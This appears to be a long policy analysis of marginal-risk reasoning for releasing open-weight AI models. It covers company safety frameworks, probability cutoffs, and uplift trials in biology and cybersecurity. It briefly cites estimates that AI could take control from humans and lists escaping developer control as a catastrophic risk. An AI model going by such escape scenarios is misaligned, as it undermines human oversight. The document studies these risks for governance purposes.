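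Greenblatt thinks there may be a reason to release weights despite the deaths this would cause. He values the lost lives at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. But he sees roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights could reduce that danger by letting outside researchers study and retrain capable models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. If the deaths from open weights continued for ten years, they would total a million, and lowering the expected loss of 20% of humanity by about 0.01 percentage points would save as many people.

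A change this small could just as easily be in the opposite direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably harmful. One reader objected that safety researchers had mostly used small open models and rarely the largest ones, so publishing only small models would keep most of the research benefit. Greenblatt replied that researchers would probably use larger models over time, but he agreed that the benefit was uncertain. The benefit would also shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to hosted models.

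Although the calculation might seem to favor such releases, he does not campaign for them, and he describes them as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But he thinks people worried mainly about takeover should not campaign against them either. He expects a release to be harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. He also wants developers to remove virology from the training data and to press for better DNA screening.

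A developer has little authority to act on this argument. Greenblatt himself calls such a release "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, has made the decision.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Greenblatt multiplies a small change in probability by an enormous loss. Some philosophers think a decision-maker may ignore a small enough probability, however bad the outcome. Without such a cutoff, someone could win any argument by describing a terrible enough outcome. For example, a stranger could demand your wallet and threaten to kill trillions of people by magic if you refuse. If you gave the threat even a minute probability, the expected deaths might seem to oblige you to hand over the wallet. A critic could use much the same reasoning to block every open-weight release, even of a weather model.

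The main objection to a probability cutoff is that the size of a probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a cutoff can lead people to ignore even a certain death. If someone is sure to die in one of ten million equally likely ways, each way has a probability of only 1 in 10 million, so a person who ignored each of them would ignore the death.

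The choice of time period raises the same problem. The hypothetical release has a 1 in 365 million chance of causing its epidemic on any given day, 1 in a million in a year, and about 1 in 10,000 in a century. A cutoff that ignores probabilities below 1 in 10 million would exclude the daily risk but include the yearly one. Since published weights stay public, the developer should count the whole period in which they could do harm. It should also group together all the ways the model could cause mass deaths, and a regulator would have to group these risks across many releases.

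Adler (2007) argues in *Why De Minimis?* that a fully rational regulator would have no use for cutoffs, and that only the limits on officials' time and reasoning could justify them. This is a good defence of the exemption for packaging chemicals, but a much weaker defence of cutoffs for a handful of the most capable open-weight models, since the cost of even an expensive study is small compared with a million deaths.

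Another defence of cutoffs bases them on abnormality rather than probability. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies to Lundgren and Stefánsson with a theory that ignores outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, meaning roughly that they would call for special explanation. A particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but a win would need no special explanation, so the possibility still counts. The theory probably would not let a developer ignore the risk of its model guiding a biological attack, because a determined group using the model that way would be shocking but not hard to explain.

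Very low estimates are also hard to rely on, because the analysis may be wrong. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 10,000. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. A cutoff would therefore be safe only for outcomes that analysts could rule out with great confidence, such as a speech-transcription model designing a virus.

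### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risk, as Zhang notes. It sets no numerical probability threshold, but defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

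The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital's computers by a gang that closely directed the model could therefore fall outside the definition, even if more than 50 patients died.

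SB 53 uses almost the same size of harm as the British criterion but has no equivalent of "once in 5,000 years". A developer could argue that a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths is not material, and a critic could argue that it is, without either contradicting the text. The law is clearer about one part of the baseline: it excludes the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (the kind of general-purpose model the law covers), so a developer can cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot.

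## Choosing the baseline for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus a baseline risk. Unlike California, a regulator could let developers include the risk from competitors' models as well as from textbooks in that baseline, and it might then reach the opposite verdict on the same release.

### Five baselines and one model

People who argue about marginal risk use at least five baselines. Each makes a different assumption about what an attacker would have without the release:

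- *No modern AI.* The attacker has search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and human helpers, but no general-purpose AI model.
- *A fixed past date.* The attacker has every tool that existed on a stated date, including any AI models, and nothing newer.
- *The developer's previous model.* The attacker has the last model that the same company released, in the form in which it released it.
- *The best closed model.* The attacker has the most capable hosted model open to the public, with its refusals, monitoring and account bans in force.
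- *The best open model.* The attacker has the most useful weights anyone has published, including versions that other people have stripped of safeguards.

Suppose a regulator lets a release add at most 5 percentage points to a novice group's chance of completing a harmful task. A developer wants to publish a new model's weights. Testers remove the model's safeguards and estimate that a novice group using it would succeed 12% of the time.

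| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 2% | 10 points | Refuse |
| Tools of 2023 | 3% | 9 points | Refuse |
| Developer's previous model | 9% | 3 points | Allow |
| Best closed model | 5% | 7 points | Refuse |
| Best open model | 11.5% | 0.5 points | Allow |

The new model is the same in every row, but a careless developer could choose a baseline that makes it look beneficial. If the best closed model would give attackers a 20% chance of success without its safeguards, comparing raw capability makes the new model, at 12%, look 8 points safer. But attackers cannot use the unguarded version, so the relevant baseline is the 5% chance they have through the company's website. That baseline rises towards 20% if they learn to get round the safeguards reliably.

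An attacker who can choose any tool would take the best one available, which here is the best open model, so the release adds about half a point. The 10 points in the top row correctly measure how much AI as a whole has raised the risk, including the share that other companies caused. The comparison with the previous model mostly measures the company's own progress. It matches the effect of the release only if the previous model was already the most useful one an attacker could get.

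### With or without AI, fixed or moving

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts baselines into two types. A *pre-AI* baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The "pre-AI" label is loose, because a 2023 baseline can include a fairly capable chatbot, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year.

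Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which type of baseline they use. This matters because a company can report "little marginal risk" with either type, and in the invented example the two figures differ by a factor of twenty. Alaga and Chen also warn that with post-AI baselines, every model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

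*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* distinguishes a *static* standard from a *marginal* assessment. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under a static standard, a developer sets the acceptable risk at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts it. Under a marginal assessment, the developer considers how much risk each model adds to what already exists when the model is released.

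The Forum sees problems with both static standards and marginal assessments. A static standard is clear and consistent, but it could handicap a company whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A marginal assessment can adapt to such changes, but one irresponsible release shifts the baseline for everyone.

Whether a baseline includes AI and whether it changes over time are separate choices. A baseline fixed today would include very capable models. A regulator could instead exclude AI from the baseline and update everything else each year, such as laboratory equipment, DNA suppliers and published research. This would meet the Forum's objection about threats unrelated to AI, and companies could not cite earlier releases to justify new ones. California's exclusion for public information works roughly this way.

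A baseline without AI is getting harder to measure. Search engines now return AI-written answers and scientists use models in their work, so testers would have to guess what a world without AI would look like. This baseline would also block releases that don't change the risk. Once one dangerous model is permanently public, every later model with the same ability would still fail the threshold, including a renamed copy of the first.

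### What the companies have written

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), by researchers who work at or with the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. It finds that at least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

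The evidence is weaker for some of the six than for others. Amazon looked for "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools. Its only example of a tool was internet search, so it may not have meant to include rival models. Microsoft explicitly counted "currently available open-weights models" among the tools it compared with.

A rival's model can change whether a company considers its own model dangerous, or how much protection the company requires for a model it already considers dangerous. The four policies below differ mainly in which of these effects a rival's model can have.

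OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High threshold for biological and chemical risk at meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That was a year before ChatGPT, so the baseline includes almost no help from AI. OpenAI considers other developers' models only when it decides on safeguards. If another developer releases a model at the High level, or at the more serious Critical level, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

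Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause permits this if its conditions are met, but the last would be difficult to meet for an open-weight release because OpenAI would need a stronger protection that survives modification, such as filtered training data. The clause is therefore more useful for loosening the rules on a hosted model than for publishing weights.

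The framework remained in force in 2026. In May, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. It keeps the 2021 baseline for biology. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it applied the older framework to Astra, an unreleased model, and could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened security and paused internal work that fell short of the new controls. It did not cite competitors as a reason to do less.

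Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. The company widened this exception in October 2024. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. But it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that the increase in risk "attributable to us would be small".

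Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3 in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

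Anthropic's new policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks Anthropic poses are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may use this argument even when it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high. In that case it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must all approve.

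Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to begin with strong requirements that it could loosen if competitors were lax. It now begins with weaker ones and promises more only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Its existing protections did not change. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an openly conditional policy, because they thought the old exception for lax competitors would have given Anthropic a reason to call its marginal risk small when it was not.

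That incentive remains, since a low marginal estimate can still help justify a decision to proceed. The added approvals and disclosures make a weak estimate easier to catch, although Anthropic still writes the estimate itself. The policy keeps a fixed date only for deciding whether a model could replace the rare specialists needed for a novel biological weapon, where Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

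In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September, but the new version still let it reduce security for a model if the model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks. The first condition is sound as a rule about security, because a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can already get.

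Google DeepMind followed in April 2026 with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged it an improvement overall but criticised its continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This weakness matters for any comparison with competitors, because the company making the comparison benefits from a favourable answer.

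Meta went furthest in defining danger relative to other models. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, based thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reached the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without that model. At that level, Meta would stop development if it could not reduce the risk.

Read literally, the test fails once two such models exist. If either could guide an attack, the attack does not depend on either one, so neither is critical. The first developer to publish might have to stop, while a developer with an identical model a week later would not. Meta's lower thresholds, called moderate and high, reduced this problem because they depended on how much a model helped. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has since set out an approach based on threat scenarios in chemical and biological weapons,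 cybersecurity, and loss of control.

### The European code and the rail principle

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats the security of a model's weights separately from the safety of the model in use. Under Commitment 6, on security, a developer need not apply the Code's protections to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. Williams and colleagues conclude that comparison with open models appears permissible for security, but find it less clear whether a developer may use competitors as a baseline for safety.

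The exemption applies only to protection against theft. It allows a developer to guard a weaker model less carefully, but does not imply that the developer may publish it. "Less capable" also needs careful definition, because a model that is worse overall may be better at the one task an attacker cares about.

European transport regulators use a principle, best known from the railways, that sounds much like marginal risk. It is called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), and it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. "Globally" means that engineers may accept a higher risk in one part of the system if they make up for it elsewhere.

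Two differences from railways weaken a developer's claim to satisfy this rule by publishing a model no more dangerous than the best open one. A new signalling system normally replaces the old one, so passengers face the risk of one system at a time, whereas a new open-weight model adds to those already available, and attackers can use them all. The railway's reference system has also usually passed an official review, while the developer's may be a rival's reckless release that no authority ever accepted. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

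They find a closer parallel in biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, a regulator may see little added risk in one more. But that regulator oversees all the laboratories and can refuse the next one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI companies could commit to standards as strict as the current ecosystem's, which resembles GAMAB without the regulator. This commitment would keep a company's standards from falling below the others', but it would not prevent standards from declining across all the companies together.

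### When another dangerous model adds nothing

An attacker who can already get a dangerous model may gain nothing from a similar one. But Williams and colleagues argue that a company can weaken its safeguards to match those of an equally capable competitor without increasing misuse only if three conditions hold. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. Open weights satisfy some of these conditions better than hosted models do.

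Using an existing model as the baseline assumes that attackers know about it. People who follow AI closely will know which open models are strongest, and often where to find versions without refusals, but a novice may know only the famous ones. Even experts may not know that a model can help with a particular weapon, because developers do not always publish such results. A release by a well-known company can therefore alert attackers to an ability that an obscure company's model already had.

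Moving between two open models of similar size is usually easy, since much the same software runs both. Moving to a much larger model can be hard because of the memory it needs. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary laptop has. If a developer publishes a small model with the same dangerous ability, many more people can use that ability. Williams and colleagues note that moving from a closed model to an open one may also be relatively difficult, so an open model that attackers find hard to run is a weak justification for loosening the safeguards on a popular hosted service.

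*The models are no more useful together than apart.* This condition is the least likely to hold for open weights. Studies of combined models have shown that attackers can give each part of a task to the model that does it best. Attackers who have a model's weights can also train it on the outputs of another. Two models with the same average score can have different weaknesses, so each can make up for the other's.

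An estimate of small marginal risk is therefore most believable when the new model closely resembles a well-known open model in size, cost and strengths. In the invented example, 0.5 points would be a fair estimate for such a model. It would be too low for a model that ran on a phone, even one with identical test scores, because more people would attempt the task.

The conditions apply only to deliberate misuse. If a model gives harmful medical advice or encourages a vulnerable user's delusions, the damage grows with the number of users, and a similar product elsewhere does not reduce it. Williams and colleagues suggest that two models that might escape human control could pose twice the risk of one, or more if they interacted.

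A company must also establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as it thinks. This is difficult with hosted models, because rivals do not reveal all their safeguards and their published test results may not be comparable. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic was uncertain how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was, and cautiously added protection as if it were dangerous. Assuming that an uncertain competitor's model is dangerous would be reckless, because the company would then use less protection for its own.

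The best open-weight model is the competitor baseline that outsiders can check most easily. Anyone with enough computing power can download it, remove its refusals and run the same tests on it and the model being considered for release. A regulator can repeat those tests.

### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger objects to the approach on moral grounds. He asks readers to imagine a laboratory so badly run that each month it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic. Its owners then learn of another laboratory that is just as bad. Krueger thinks this obviously does not make their conduct acceptable. He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an excuse, but doubts that it can excuse endangering everybody's lives. He also thinks the argument undermines cooperation, since developers ought to be agreeing not to build unacceptably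 dangerous systems at all.

Supporters of marginal risk can accept his verdict on the laboratory. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, the second raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%. Its marginal risk is therefore almost as large as its total risk, so its owners cannot appeal to marginal risk to excuse it.

The disagreement is real only where the harm would happen anyway. A reader of Krueger's essay supplied an example with up to three AI developers. Each has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe:

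| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | about 89.3% | about 2.9 points |

All three developers are equally dangerous, but only the third would meet a limit of 5 points, and only because the risk was already so high. The reader meant this to correct Krueger's assumption that each developer's share would be a third to a tenth of the total. It also supports Krueger's main complaint, because a marginal limit is most lenient when the total risk is highest.

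Supporters of a marginal baseline reply that a safeguard protects nobody if it changes no outcome. A third developer that withdrew would give up its benefits, and perhaps its influence on the others, to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 2.9 percentage points. A company that guards a model closely while attackers download an equivalent one has spent money that might have saved lives if it had gone to DNA screening or better software.

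This is right about a company acting alone, but it can be wrong about the companies together. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the cancer. But if four of the owners had protected the worker, the cancer would not have developed. Courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable.

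The owners' excuse assumes that the others' behaviour is fixed, and Anthropic's definition makes a similar assumption with the word "unavoidably". The assumption is correct for weights that are already public, but it is usually false for a rival's hosted model, because the rival can strengthen its safeguards next week or a regulator can make it do so. The assumption is even weaker for a model the rival has not yet released.

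A developer deciding whether to publish weights has good reason to count existing open models in its baseline, but much less reason to count closed or forthcoming ones. If it publishes because a rival's hosted model is poorly guarded, nobody can recall the weights later, even if the rival improves its safeguards.

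## Measuring how much a release adds

A limit of 5 percentage points on added risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a model raises an attacker's chance of success by 3 points or by 10. Developers mostly test models in isolation, which leaves out the person who would use the model, the obstacles that person would face and the number of people who would try.

### From a test score to a harm

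An estimate of risk needs five quantities:

1. *Capability* is what the model can do in a test.
2. *Uplift* is how much the model raises a real person's chance of completing the task, compared with the baseline tools.
3. *Attempts* are the number of people who try, multiplied by how often each of them tries.
4. *The success rate* is the share of attempts that work in the real world, where attackers also have to buy materials, avoid the police and get past defences.
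5. *Harm* is the damage from each success.

Developers have thousands of capability scores but only a handful of uplift trials. Evidence on the other three quantities is poor even for ordinary cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers reveal little, mostly about their successes, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

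Even capability is harder to measure for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that testing modified versions is necessary. The developer has to find the most dangerous version that a capable team could make, as OpenAI tried to do before it published weights in 2025.

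### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of uplift in a real biology laboratory, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and worked alone, without instructions, choosing their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

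Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies run alongside a model to block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the model cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

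Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but Hong and colleagues compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so one such result could easily be due to chance. More persuasively, for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, though the plausible range was again wide, from 0.74 to 2.62.

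The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models dated from mid-2025, and the people using them had four hours of training in prompting. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### How many people a trial needs

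The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that gap. The tasks proved much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore very weak evidence against a doubling of the odds, though it is fair evidence against a huge effect.

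A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power. If these rates are 1% and 2%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300.

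| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.105% | about 6.4 million |

Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take a trial about thirty times the size of the Massachusetts one, but that doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying. The last row shows the increase that just met the limit in the earlier biological attack example.

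### The megamouse study

In the 1970s, American toxicologists tried to measure a small effect directly by feeding a known carcinogen to some 24,000 mice. They wanted to find the dose that gives tumours to an extra 1% of animals. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012), a review for Britain's Food Standards Agency, lists this "megamouse" study with two later ones, on rats and trout. The trout researchers used 40,800 fish to look for 10 extra liver tumours per 10,000 fish, which is still a thousand times the one-in-a-million risk that regulators wanted to know about.

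The megamouse results also left the shape of the dose-response curve unclear, because liver tumours rose roughly in line with the dose, while bladder tumours rose steeply only at the higher doses.

Testing at high doses takes far fewer animals, so regulators start there and extrapolate downwards. If a tenth of mice develop tumours without exposure, detecting an increase of one percentage point takes about 15,000 mice per group by the same formula, but detecting an increase to half the mice takes fewer than 20 per group.

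### What a high dose would be for a model

Testers can make a model's effects easier to see, for example by giving participants more time, more training or a better laboratory, or by letting them use a more capable model than the one up for release. However, nobody has a rule for scaling such results down. A high dose of a chemical is more of the same substance, and toxicologists can usually assume that less of a carcinogen does less harm. But a less skilled person may well gain more from a model than an expert does.

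Dividing the task into steps is a more promising substitute. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each. The novice's chance of completing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If the model raises the chance at each step to 46%, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.46⁵, or about 2%. Testers could detect the change in the steps with about 210 people per group, if everyone attempted all five and the results were independent. That is less than a tenth as many as they would need if they counted only completed attacks.

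For this to work, the testers would have to give each person the right materials for the next step even if they failed the previous one. They would also need more than 210 people in practice, because someone who is good at one step is probably good at the others. If the list of steps omits one that nearly every novice fails, the estimate will be far too high, and if the model's main benefit is helping people with that step, the testers will miss it.

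### Showing that uplift is small

Like the FDA's "no residue", a finding of no significant uplift may only mean that the test was too weak, as the engineering guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns.

In an ordinary trial, researchers start by assuming that the model adds nothing, and they abandon that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. In *equivalence testing*, they instead start by assuming that the difference is at least as large as a stated margin, and the developer needs data strong enough to reject this. A regulator needs only the one-sided version, called a *non-inferiority* test, because a model that hinders attackers is not a problem. The developer passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for uplift is below the margin.

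The table applies both tests to four invented trials, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Trial | Estimated uplift (95% interval), in points | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 (−8 to 12) | No significant difference | Fail |
| Large | 0 (−1.5 to 1.5) | No significant difference | Pass |
| Large | 2 (0.5 to 3.5) | Significant uplift | Pass |
| Large | 8 (5.5 to 10.5) | Significant uplift | Fail |

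If a developer may publish whenever it finds no significant uplift, running a small, noisy trial makes it more likely that the developer can publish. A non-inferiority test instead gives the developer a reason to pay for a large trial, because the model is more likely to fail the test if the trial is small.

The Massachusetts trial would fail with a 5-point margin because its interval for the difference in completion rates, by a common approximation, runs from about −10 to +7 points. Even if the models added nothing, a trial with the same internet success rate would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing, five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

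A regulator should set the margin before the developer sees the trial data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and requires researchers to fix it before they see the data, as regulators do for non-inferiority trials. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for choosing it afterwards. Even if these methods are statistically sound, a developer could use them to set the margin at the smallest uplift its trial ruled out, and then claim that anything smaller does not matter.

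The margin also has to suit the baseline success rate. An increase of five percentage points is modest when half of novices already succeed, but it would also allow a rise from 1% to 6%. When success is rare, it makes more sense to limit the ratio, for example with a rule that a model may not double the chance of success. The Massachusetts trial could not have shown that this rule was met either, because the interval for its ratio extended to 2.62.

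AI researchers already use equivalence tests for other purposes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined whether models' scores on safety benchmarks change when the models run inside different agent software. The paper used a margin of 2 points, which it describes as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence.

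### Later trials

Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model against a margin set in advance. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, some used it to improve a plan they had already written, and others had only a search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

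Uplift counted as material only if the improvement was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. But experts judged the model's instruction to be at least expert-level in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, so the results of a test of capability alone would have been more alarming.

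Amazon's rule uses the margin differently from a non-inferiority test. The rule protects against false alarms, because each added condition makes uplift harder to find, as does a small sample. A regulator making a cautious decision about publishing weights would want the reverse, and would ask the developer to show that the improvement on every important measure was below 10% of the scale. The scores were also experts' guesses about what would work, because nobody carried out the plans. After the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter. The model then no longer exceeded the thresholds, but the filter would not have protected published weights.

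Cybersecurity trials can let participants carry out attacks on practice computers. The research organisation RAND ran one with 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found mostly insignificant uplift. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group completed the two harder attacks, so the trial could show little about uplift on those. Refusals also slowed down half the participants with AI. Users of modified open weights would seldom face such refusals.

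The trial with people ended in January 2026, and its result was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that needed no real knowledge of hacking. A developer who relied on the January trial to justify publishing a newer model's weights in April would have been badly wrong.

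Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, found a much larger effect in a much smaller trial. They paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission) and gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. After eight hours, 13 of the 20 people with AI had found a weakness on the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without. The same AI working alone scored higher than the average person using it (76 points against 66) but never got into the internal network, so a developer who tested only the model would have missed how much it helped people there.

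All these trials compared people using AI with people who had none, so they measure the combined contribution of AI, the top row in the earlier table of baselines. A developer that claims its model adds little to existing open models needs a control group that uses the best of them. The difference between the groups would probably be smaller, so the trial would have to be larger.

### Uplift as months of earlier access

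If a similar open model will appear soon anyway, a release mostly changes when attackers get the capability. One can then estimate its effect without measuring how much the model helps compared with no AI at all:

*added harm ≈ extra harm per month of unguarded access × months by which the release brings it forward*

Greenblatt estimated that open weights able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. At that rate, a developer who published such a model three months before anyone else would add about 25,000 expected deaths.

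AISI has measured a related delay, between closed models and open ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matched each open model to the earlier closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. It tested models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task, and on simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

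GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months.

AISI considers the results on the long attacks weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. The results apply only to hacking, and they do not show whether open models will soon match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. When progress is fast, a four-month gap means a much larger difference in capability.

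Price matters too, because it affects how many attacks people can afford to attempt. One long run cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

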